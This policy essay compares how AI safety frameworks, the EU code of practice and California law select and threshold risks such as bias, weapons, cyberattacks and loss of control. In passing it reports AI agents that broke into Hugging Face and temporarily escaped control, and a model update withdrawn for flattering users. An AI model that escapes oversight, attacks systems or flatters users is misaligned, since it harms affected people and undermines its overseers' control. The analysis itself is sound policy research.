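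The International AI Safety Report sets standards for individual sources but has no equivalent of NIST's rule that a risk must have existing empirical evidence. For the interim edition, a good source had to describe its methods, highlight its limitations and discuss objections, among other things, but peer review was optional. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence for some risks consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Without a rule like NIST's, every edition could include a section on loss of control, which NIST left out of its profile.

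The 2026 edition added a requirement that risks be "emerging", meaning that they arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues wanted to complement the UN panel's work. They also argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that policymakers' evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited. In the foreword, Bengio says the change followed "extensive consultation" but doesn't say with whom.

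These reasons explain the removal of bias fairly well, since Bengio had already called it "a well-evidenced problem" in 2024. They would also justify removing the section on AI-generated media, for which the 2026 edition reports robust evidence, but that section stayed. It is also unclear why loneliness among companion app users is closer to the frontier than the electricity that frontier models consume.

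Market concentration is the most puzzling omission. Bengio and colleagues say that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a good reason to expect few companies at the frontier. Their footnote on the narrower scope gives examples of what they left out, but mentions neither concentration nor the global divide. "Emerging" seems to describe the list as a whole better than it explains why each harm was included or left out.

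The narrowing also reversed an earlier plan. In a note at the end of the interim edition, Bengio said he wanted the next report to cover the global divide and the environment in more detail. The January 2025 report had a section on each, but the report a year later dropped both sections.

How much this matters depends on who covers the remaining harms. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's report has seven domains, including environmental implications, human rights and child safety. No domain is named after bias, privacy or copyright, though the first two could come under human rights. Tech Policy Press credits the panel with confronting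 the concentration of computing power, data and talent more directly than earlier UN documents on AI, but criticises it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control.

### Who decides what goes in

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give the chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. The advisory panel should meet at least twice during work on each report. It comments on drafts and sees a near-final version. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

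The UK government wrote these rules for the interim and January 2025 editions and planned to review them before any further reports. One rule was that reports should aim to cover all the risks of the AI systems in scope. The 2026 edition would break that rule, because it deliberately leaves out known risks of general-purpose AI.

The writers have full discretion over the content, so governments have no veto, although governments nominate panel members and the UK provides much of the secretariat. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep doing so until the report has a suitable long-term international home. The January 2025 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the chair's views, although the chair had the final say on its wording.

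The panel's influence over the list may have declined. In the interim edition, Bengio thanked its members for "initially shaping the report's scope". In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) described their contribution as "technical feedback only", as does the 2026 edition. The United States had a representative on the panel for the first two editions but is not among the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues count for 2026.

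The interim report's team took no input from the private sector, to avoid conflicts of interest, but then invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI also reviewed the second. These companies were commenting on a list of harms that their own products might cause. The writers did not have to accept their comments, and also heard from groups that don't sell AI models, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation.

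The writing group changed along with the scope. MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report* names Tobin South as leader of the 2025 section on privacy risks and Shayne Longpre as leader of the section on copyright. Neither was in the 2026 writing group, though South informally reviewed that edition.

Disagreement mostly appears in the body of the text. Bengio and colleagues, for example, report that some economists expect new jobs to offset losses, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. This shows that experts disagree about a risk, but not whether any contributor wanted a different list of risks. The interim edition had an appendix for such objections, called "Differing views". The contents lists of the two later editions have no equivalent. Panel members may have been satisfied, or they may just not have asked to have an objection noted.

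### Criticism of the scope

Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland was the only panel member to use the appendix. He found the interim edition's tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He asked future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem. He also considered it a significant omission that the text did not discuss human rights assessments, which can identify problems before anyone builds or deploys a system.

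Bengio conceded in the same edition that the short timetable had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly", and noted that broader coverage might mean less depth. The January 2025 edition added, near the start, that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective most of the time and in most applications. But neither full edition has a section on education or human rights, and only the risk sections on manipulation deal directly with democratic debate.

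Other critics think severe future dangers distract governments from present harms, though their targets are mostly broader than the report. Amnesty International's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* accused governments of paying lip service to human rights in the declaration, which the 2026 edition cites to explain its focus. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance. At a summit session on the 2026 edition, a speaker also wanted more attention to lost autonomy, manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* calls her Alondra, presumably the senior adviser Alondra Nelson. She argued that these harms compound one another and threaten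 democracy.

The criticism that the risks are speculative applies to only part of the 2026 list. Bengio and colleagues report at least early real-world evidence for six of the eight risks. The exceptions are biological and chemical weapons, where the concern rests largely on what models can do in tests, and loss of control. Both were also among the thirteen risks in the 2025 edition, so the list has become more speculative on average even though it gained no speculative risks.

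The best support for the opposite concern, that the report understates the danger, comes from its drafters. They finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI shared test results for o3, which did much better than any earlier model in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers of the risk assessments to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote them.

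The 2026 edition has become outdated in the same way. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In September, Bengio told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and called the agents that had attacked other systems uncontrolled. He was not criticising the report, and the agents' temporary escape was less serious than a loss of control with no clear way back. But a reader relying on the February text would not know that the escape had happened. When the Australian government revised its pages in June, it listed no Key Update more recent than November 2025.

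## How developer frameworks and the EU code of practice set a severity threshold

The International AI Safety Report does not group harms by severity, but severity is the main thing AI developers consider. Their frameworks cover disaster-scale harms and leave most others to separate policies and tests. The EU code of practice began with a broader compulsory list but ended close to the developers' position, despite protests from politicians who had negotiated the law behind it.

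### What counts as severe

OpenAI gives the clearest figures. Under its Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says in a footnote that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It says its other safety work addresses many harms below that level.

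OpenAI's framework has two capability levels for each risk it tracks. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025.

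That version was still in use in late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the same three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not finished the rewrite when it decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

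Anthropic started with almost the same figures. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The company has revised the policy many times since, and the current version, 3.4, has been in effect since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a roadmap for safety work and rules for regular risk reports.

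Anthropic's risk reports show which dangers it examines under the policy. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings and describes new thresholds for two other risks, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic works from threat models, which are accounts of how a harm could happen. In its assessment of misalignment, it argues for eight numbered claims, most of them about how likely a harm is or whether safeguards would contain it. Anthropic selects risks for the report by severity, but its conclusions also depend on probability.

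Google DeepMind describes severity in words. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. It defines a Critical Capability Level as the level of capability at which a model could pose such a risk without added safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged the last two, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The commentary calls the update an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This limited accountability matters more when a company defines severity in words, because outsiders have no figure to hold it to.

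Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a similarly short list: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026), Meta announced it as a more rigorous successor to its earlier framework. None of these four developers has a category for discrimination, which makes NVIDIA and Cohere unusual in having one.

### Two cases under OpenAI's criteria

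OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It based these criteria partly on a framework Meta published in early 2025. Meta applied similar criteria to outcomes, but used "catastrophic" instead of "severe" and did not include "measurable".

The table below applies the criteria to the hiring tool that wrongly rejected 60 qualified applicants, 45 of them women, and to a model that can plan and carry out cyberattacks on its own. It is an illustration, not an assessment by OpenAI.

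| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biased hiring tool | Model that automates cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Passes if any harm counts: the tool ranks women too low, so they lose interviews | Passes: the model finds a flaw in a power company's software and an attacker uses it to cut off electricity |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Passes: an auditor can compare rejection rates for men and women | Passes: a developer can have the model attack practice systems |
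| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | **Fails:** 60 people lose the chance of a job | Passes if attacks could disable power, hospitals and payments across a large country |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | Probably fails: biased hiring is much older than 2021 | Passes: a few people could do what used to take a large team of experts |
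| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Probably fails: the employer can reconsider the applicants, and a court can award compensation | Passes: patients and businesses suffer as soon as the power fails |

The hiring tool first fails on the severity criterion. OpenAI's first criterion already asks for a path to severe harm, so a strict reader could reject the tool there, but that reading would make the severity criterion almost redundant.

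A tool could hold back women's careers across a whole country and still not count as severe. Suppose each of the 60 applicants lost a year's pay of $60,000, for a total of $3.6 million. About 56,000 employers would have to make the same mistake before the losses reached $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean. By then, more than three million qualified people would have lost a year's pay. Even this overstates the economic damage, because most of the employers would have hired and paid someone else.

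The cyberattack model passes less easily than the table suggests. A White House estimate put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, at about $10 billion. NotPetya is one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record, yet that damage is at most a twentieth of OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI therefore has to rely on a threat model of attacks that have never happened. It accepts this, noting that new risks may need significant safeguards before anyone has suffered the harm. NIST, by contrast, required existing evidence for its generative AI profile, although it applied the rule loosely to biological weapons.

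A harm can also be severe enough and still not be tracked. A nuclear explosion could kill far more people than OpenAI's definition requires, but in 2025 the company stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities. It argued that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody outside government can fully study the risk, and that anyone building a weapon would also need fissile material and special equipment. OpenAI now lists these capabilities under its "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop threat models and tests. The other four categories concern AI systems that act autonomously or evade safeguards. A research category can later become a tracked one.

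The last criterion is hardest for slow harms to meet. Damage that builds up over ten years isn't felt all at once, and a company can usually argue that governments have time to respond. Such a harm can qualify only if it is irreparable, which is hard to show in advance.

### Where developers deal with the other harms

These companies also work on harms that their frameworks leave out. OpenAI handles persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It also studies bias in its products and how its products affect users' emotional well-being.

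Developers publish the results of some of this work in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on health and hallucinations, and a section on responses to users under 18, all separate from the chapter on the Preparedness Framework. In one of its system cards, Anthropic puts tests for child safety, self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, social bias and election integrity under "Safeguards and harmlessness". Google DeepMind says its framework complements Google's other responsibility and safety practices.

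The important difference between tracked harms and other harms is what a company has promised to do about a bad result. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the High level in a tracked category until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule for a model that gives biased answers or bad medical advice.

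OpenAI has already delayed work because of tracked risks. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It did so after agents had broken into Hugging Face and early tests had suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber activity.

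Other findings can also affect a product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update it had already released because the model excessively flattered users. It then said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, but this practice was not part of its Preparedness Framework. Outsiders are less likely to notice when a company relaxes an internal launch rule than when it changes a published threshold.

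Developers can change their published thresholds. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. That commitment depended on sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026, and the table of contents now lists these levels only as the subject of an appendix.

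### The EU code's compulsory and wider lists

The safety and security chapter of the EU code applies only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that the AI Act describes as having systemic risk. Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

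Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types in the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code lists examples that might fall under these types, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power.

The signatory lists the risks that its model could create, examines the nature and sources of each one, and then decides which are systemic. Those risks go through the same process as the four compulsory ones. The signatory analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, and does not go ahead with the model until it is. Discrimination could therefore stop a release in the EU if the signatory judged it to be a systemic risk. But the signatory makes that judgement itself, whereas it cannot leave out cyberattacks, which are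 among the compulsory four.

If the hiring tool is a chatbot built on one of these models, the model's provider would have to consider discrimination in its search for other risks. It could then decide that the problem comes from how an employer uses the chatbot, and leave discrimination out of the full assessment. If the tool is an ordinary statistical model, the code does not apply. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, including recruitment systems, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules.

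The split between the two lists affects how companies write their frameworks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the code. It has four primary categories of risk and a separate place for additional systemic risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, lists only the four compulsory risks: cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The search for other risks added no entry for discrimination or anything else from the wider set. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have considered more risks in private.

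### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed six compulsory risks. Four correspond to the current list, and the other two were the automation of AI research and large-scale illegal discrimination. The draft also listed further risks that signatories could consider.

The third draft, in March 2025, cut the compulsory list to four risks. It moved discrimination, along with other threats to fundamental rights, to a second list of risks for "potential consideration". The final text of July 2025 kept the four but also requires signatories to work through the five types of risk when they look for others. For that search, the third draft had mostly offered a list of suggestions.

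Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act objected to the third draft of the code in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They argued that Parliament and the EU's member governments had agreed to cover risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code of practice should not narrow a law by making it voluntary to assess those risks. They were partly concerned about who had the authority to decide, because elected politicians had voted on the Act, while independent experts had drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups.

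Digital rights groups, including the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, also opposed the change. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights alongside public health and safety, without ranking them. Critics therefore saw no legal basis for requiring every provider to examine loss of control while letting each decide whether to examine discrimination. They also pointed out that discrimination by automated systems is well documented.

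The case for the shorter list depends on another part of the same definition, which the drafters had to follow. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small, old models and simple statistical rankings can also discriminate, so it is hard to argue that discrimination is specific to the most advanced models. Bengio led the code's working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and the International AI Safety Report dropped its section on bias a few months later for a similar reason.

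Industry groups complained throughout the drafting that the code went beyond the Act and would be too burdensome. Model developers also tend to argue that discrimination depends on how a customer uses a model, so the customer should test for it. An employer knows which jobs it is filling and who applied, while the developer may not know that anyone is using its model to screen applicants. SIIA drew a similar distinction when it asked NIST to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers.

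Neither argument fully explains the final list. Manipulation stayed compulsory, even though it also depends heavily on what users do and people spread propaganda long before advanced models existed. The argument about customers is weaker when one model serves a whole economy. If thousands of employers build their hiring tools on the same model, each can test its own tool, but only the model's developer can correct a bias they all inherit. The Act also requires that a systemic risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", which describes this problem well.

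The final text of the code lets a provider decide at the start that large-scale discrimination is outside the full assessment. The drafters could have required providers to assess discrimination that came from the model itself and left employers responsible for the rest. Providers would then have had to test for it, even if most went on to find the risk acceptable.

### California's lower figure

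California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

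NotPetya's $10 billion in damage would easily exceed California's $1 billion figure, though the attack would count only if an AI model had carried it out without meaningful oversight. The hiring tool's harm would also reach $1 billion if about 280 employers used it, at $3.6 million each. It would still fall outside the law, even with a lower threshold, because lost wages are not obviously a loss of property, the employers' decisions are not a single incident, and discrimination is not among the listed events.

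OpenAI uses the California figures in its Frontier Governance Framework but mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. The company therefore has two definitions of severe harm, one starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion and the other at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

However, the governance framework's top two capability tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word. OpenAI cut the financial threshold by a factor of at least 200 without requiring the same safeguards for less capable models. For these risks, the threshold figures help determine what kinds of harm OpenAI looks for but seem to have little effect on when it acts.

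## Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

NIST, the International AI Safety Report, the largest developers and the EU code all cover the use of AI to build weapons or attack computer systems, though they disagree about many other harms.

Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks meets every criterion for inclusion in these frameworks. A biological attack could kill thousands of people, so it meets the developers' severity thresholds. The danger grows as the best models become more capable, so it counts as "emerging" in the 2026 International AI Safety Report and as specific to high-impact capabilities under EU law. Researchers can study whether a model would help an attacker without waiting for an attack, and NIST accepted such studies as evidence. Misuse is also the least awkward risk for a company to list, because someone outside the company is to blame.

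What remains in dispute is which kinds of help count, and how much help is too much.

### From "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities"

In the April 2024 draft of its generative AI profile, NIST called the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons "CBRN Information". It covered easier access to "materially nefarious information" about such weapons or "other dangerous biological materials". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NIST that the category was both too broad and too narrow.

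NIST's draft definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information was too broad because most information about dangerous organisms is harmless. The anthrax bacterium is a known biological weapon, but it also occurs in nature, and vets need to know about it. "Dangerous biological materials" could even include a laboratory reagent that gives one person a severe allergic reaction. The draft also suggested removing CBRN information from training data, so a developer that took the definition literally might delete much ordinary microbiology without making anyone safer.

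It was too narrow because a model can help someone without telling them anything secret. Johns Hopkins cited AI-controlled laboratory robots and models that coach novices through practical laboratory work. It proposed the name "CBRN Capabilities" for AI capabilities, including access to information, that could enable society-wide harm. This definition would have addressed both complaints, since it sets a minimum severity and covers the robots.

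Johns Hopkins also wanted NIST to separate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, because each calls for different precautions. AI tools for designing biological molecules were advancing quickly, while comparable tools for nuclear and radiological design were not. An organisation with a limited budget for risk assessment would do better to start with pathogens that could cause a pandemic than to spread its effort over all four.

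NIST partly revised the category, renaming it "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and adding "design capabilities" to the definition. That phrase fits a tool that designs a molecule better than a robot that makes one, though NIST also mentions help with production and use in the longer discussion that follows. NIST did not add a minimum severity, and it broadened "dangerous biological materials" to "dangerous materials or agents". It kept the four kinds of weapon in one category, although the discussion has nothing specific to nuclear or radiological weapons.

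Others have since separated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025, and the International AI Safety Report has a section that covers only biological and chemical risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test for AI risks in chemistry alone that Scale AI developed in partnership with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI. The EU code still treats all four as one compulsory risk.

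### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. Some such comparison is hard to avoid because, as NIST notes in a footnote to the profile, harm presumes a baseline that the harmful thing makes worse.

Suppose researchers give 200 novices a harmless laboratory exercise. Half can use a search engine, and the other half can also use an AI model. If 10 people in the first group and 20 in the second finish the exercise, the model has raised the success rate by ten percentage points. Researchers call this difference uplift. To calculate the marginal risk, they would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do.

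*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2024) is the first draft of NIST's AI 800-1 guidelines. It is for developers of dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Under the draft, a developer writes threat profiles, each naming a capability, someone who might abuse it, and the harmful task they could carry out. The developer then estimates how far the model would increase the task's scale, cut its cost or make it more effective, compared with the other resources that person has. The developer also considers whether something outside the model, such as controls on physical materials, would stop the harm anyway.

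Four researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) also argued that decisions about releasing a model should depend on marginal risk, which they defined as the risk beyond that of existing technology and models already on the market. If a new model adds little risk, they said, delaying it achieves little, and the developer should consider helping defenders instead. For example, it could give makers of critical software early access to the model to find and fix their security flaws.

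This proposal's weakness is its moving baseline. If each new model raises the success rate in the laboratory exercise by two percentage points over the previous one, no single release looks dangerous, but after ten releases the rate has gone from 10% to 30%. OpenAI avoids this problem with a fixed baseline, asking whether a harm was already possible with the tools of about 2021. But under a fixed baseline, a developer may withhold a new model for giving help that anyone can already get from a free one. A developer could sensibly use the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous the technology has become and the moving one to judge whether withholding a particular model would help.

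Models whose weights anyone can download make the problem worse. Developers cannot recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. Once one company has released such a model, every later model of similar ability has a low marginal risk. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment by Schuett, Williams and other GovAI researchers that has the same title as the draft, recommended that developers not release a model's weights if it is more capable than all existing models.

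Schuett and colleagues objected mainly to the use of risk estimates in AI 800-1. Developers were to compare the estimated risk of misuse with a level they considered unacceptable, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a rare attack. Schuett and colleagues wanted release decisions to depend on capability thresholds, which developers can test for, with risk estimates helping to set those thresholds. They also warned that a high benchmark score may mislead, because a model may have memorised the answers or users may be unable to benefit from its knowledge. They suggested uplift studies as one way to check.

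The two comments are largely compatible, since a capability threshold can specify an amount of uplift. They differ on models that match what is already available. The Princeton group would seldom delay releasing such a model, while a developer using fixed capability thresholds would still need adequate safeguards before releasing it.

### Whether misuse is a separate subject

AI 800-1 leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination, and refers developers to other guidance on them. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) argues that misuse extends the risks of older automated decision-making, so developers should manage both together. Attackers can use a model's biases to reconstruct some of its training data, or destabilise a market by planting a bias in a model that banks rely on. Faulty outputs during testing can also hide a misuse risk from the developer.

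The hiring tool's bias would count as misuse if a saboteur had tampered with the training data to make it rank women lower, but not if the bias came from the employer's own past decisions, in which case AI 800-1 would not apply. The 60 rejected applicants would be equally badly off in both cases, and the same audit would reveal the problem. EPIC's case for joint management is convincing here, but it is much weaker for weapons, because a model that helps a novice with laboratory work has little in common with software that scores loan applications.

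EPIC also objected to the draft's suggestion that some safeguards may be worth using even if they reduce users' privacy. This conflict is hard to avoid because a company that checks conversations for misuse has to examine those of innocent users too.

### What became of AI 800-1

The second draft of AI 800-1, NIST's voluntary guidance, was published in January 2025 and appears to be the latest version. It still used the definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's executive order, although Schuett and colleagues had pointed out that at least 180 existing models met the definition's technical criteria and that developers could not easily tell which of them posed a "serious risk". President Trump revoked the order the same month.

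NIST has since begun drafting guidance specifically on measuring uplift. On 24 November 2026, it opened a consultation on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027. An earlier draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests that researchers run on a model by itself. In AI 800-1, NIST told developers to compare a model with the alternatives, but Schuett and colleagues complained that it did not explain how to make the estimates. Agreed methods would make it easier to compare companies' results, though people could still disagree about how much uplift is acceptable.

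### Evidence on weapons

In 2024, NIST's profile reported that language models gave minimal help to people planning a biological attack, a finding from studies by OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and others.

Johns Hopkins had already found some of this research less reassuring. In OpenAI's study, experts with access to GPT-4 were more accurate on all five measures of attack planning, but the differences were not statistically significant. A small study with that result cannot establish whether a model helps. None of the studies had measured how much help people would get from a model trained specifically on virology papers, or from a language model used together with a biological design tool.

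In 2024, NIST wrote that making chemical or biological weapons "will continue to require" expertise, materials and infrastructure. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives a more worrying assessment. It says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It also says it is hard to judge how far the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds attackers back.

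These findings do not directly contradict each other, because NIST described how much help researchers had measured, while the developers described what they could not rule out. Models had become much more capable in the meantime, but the companies also applied a more cautious standard, adding safeguards without proof that a model would help a real attacker. That is reasonable for a harm this severe, but it makes the number of models with extra safeguards poor evidence of how many are dangerous.

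Developers still take such precautions. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. Legitimate researchers ask many of the same questions as people planning attacks, so safeguards can obstruct both. The Johns Hopkins complaint about overly broad categories applies here too.

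The threshold for novel weapons in Anthropic's August risk report concerns experts who can design a new weapon, which may increase the damage a single attack can do. The early studies of attack planning concern a different danger, that novices will learn to make known weapons and so increase the number of possible attackers.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

Evidence on cyberattacks is easier to find because criminals carry them out every day. In 2024, NIST said generative AI lowered the barriers to hacking, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It also noted reports that language models could already find some security flaws and write code to exploit them.

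The Princeton researchers thought AI 800-1 focused too much on individual models. They expected many of the most serious threats to come from agents, which can try an attack, see how the target responds and adapt. They also pointed out that an older model may become much more dangerous if someone gives it better tools or more computing power, and a test of the model alone would not detect this.

By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers were using AI. In one major competition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software and placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. Bengio and colleagues were still unsure whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level.

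On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

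This account partly resolves the doubt in the February report about whether attacks had become more frequent, at least for this type of attack. It also supports the Princeton argument for helping defenders. A company that delays its most advanced model does little to stop an attacker using a cheap open one, whereas an organisation that installs its security updates may well be safe from attacks using either model.

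An up-to-date system may not be safe from a model like Astra, which can find unknown flaws that no update fixes yet. Developers design their thresholds mainly for this more serious danger. The attacks that the British agency describes are already happening, but a company could comply fully with its own framework and still do little about them, especially if the attackers use another company's model.

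### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Most misuse harms one person or one business at a time. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines, AI 800-1, cover weapons along with child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of real people, which the institute called "current harms". A developer that followed AI 800-1 would write a threat profile for a teenager who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate, as well as one for a terrorist group. NIST's profile has an entry for abusive imagery and mentions phishing under information security, but none of its twelve entries is specifically about fraud. The International AI Safety Report puts scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes under criminal activity.

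Most developers have no capability threshold for any of these, mainly because the harms don't meet their standards for severity. If each victim of AI-assisted fraud lost $1,000, OpenAI's financial threshold would require at least 200 million victims. A sexual deepfake comes closer to meeting OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or irreversible, because the victim can seldom get every copy deleted. But OpenAI's measures of severity are a poor guide to how much a victim suffers.

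Fraud is also hard to separate from the cyberattacks that developers do track. A model that can write a convincing fake bank message that might cost a pensioner their savings can write an equally convincing one from a manager to an engineer at a power company, which could give an attacker the password to the company's network.

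## Loss of control

An AI system that escaped human control could do damage similar to that of misuse without anyone intending harm. The frameworks disagree far more about loss of control than about weapons or cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report, the EU code and most large developers' frameworks list it in some form. NIST has never included it as an entry in a list of risks, though researchers were asking for something similar before the AI RMF was finished.

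### Berkeley's requests in 2022

NIST's 2021 concept paper for the AI RMF mentioned catastrophic risks to society and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) quotes this passage and adds that NIST wanted guidance practical enough for developers to use. The four researchers, all at UC Berkeley, assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write such guidance, so they drafted some themselves.

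The draft by Barrett and colleagues told organisations to look for catastrophic effects when assessing a system, and gave them a scale for rating impacts, adapted from one that NIST already used for information security. They badly wanted NIST to cover the subject, but for version 1.0 they proposed only guidance that a developer could apply straight away and that someone else could check. Methods for measuring alignment did not yet meet those criteria, so they put them on a list of ideas for later versions, along with methods for measuring a system's potential to improve itself.

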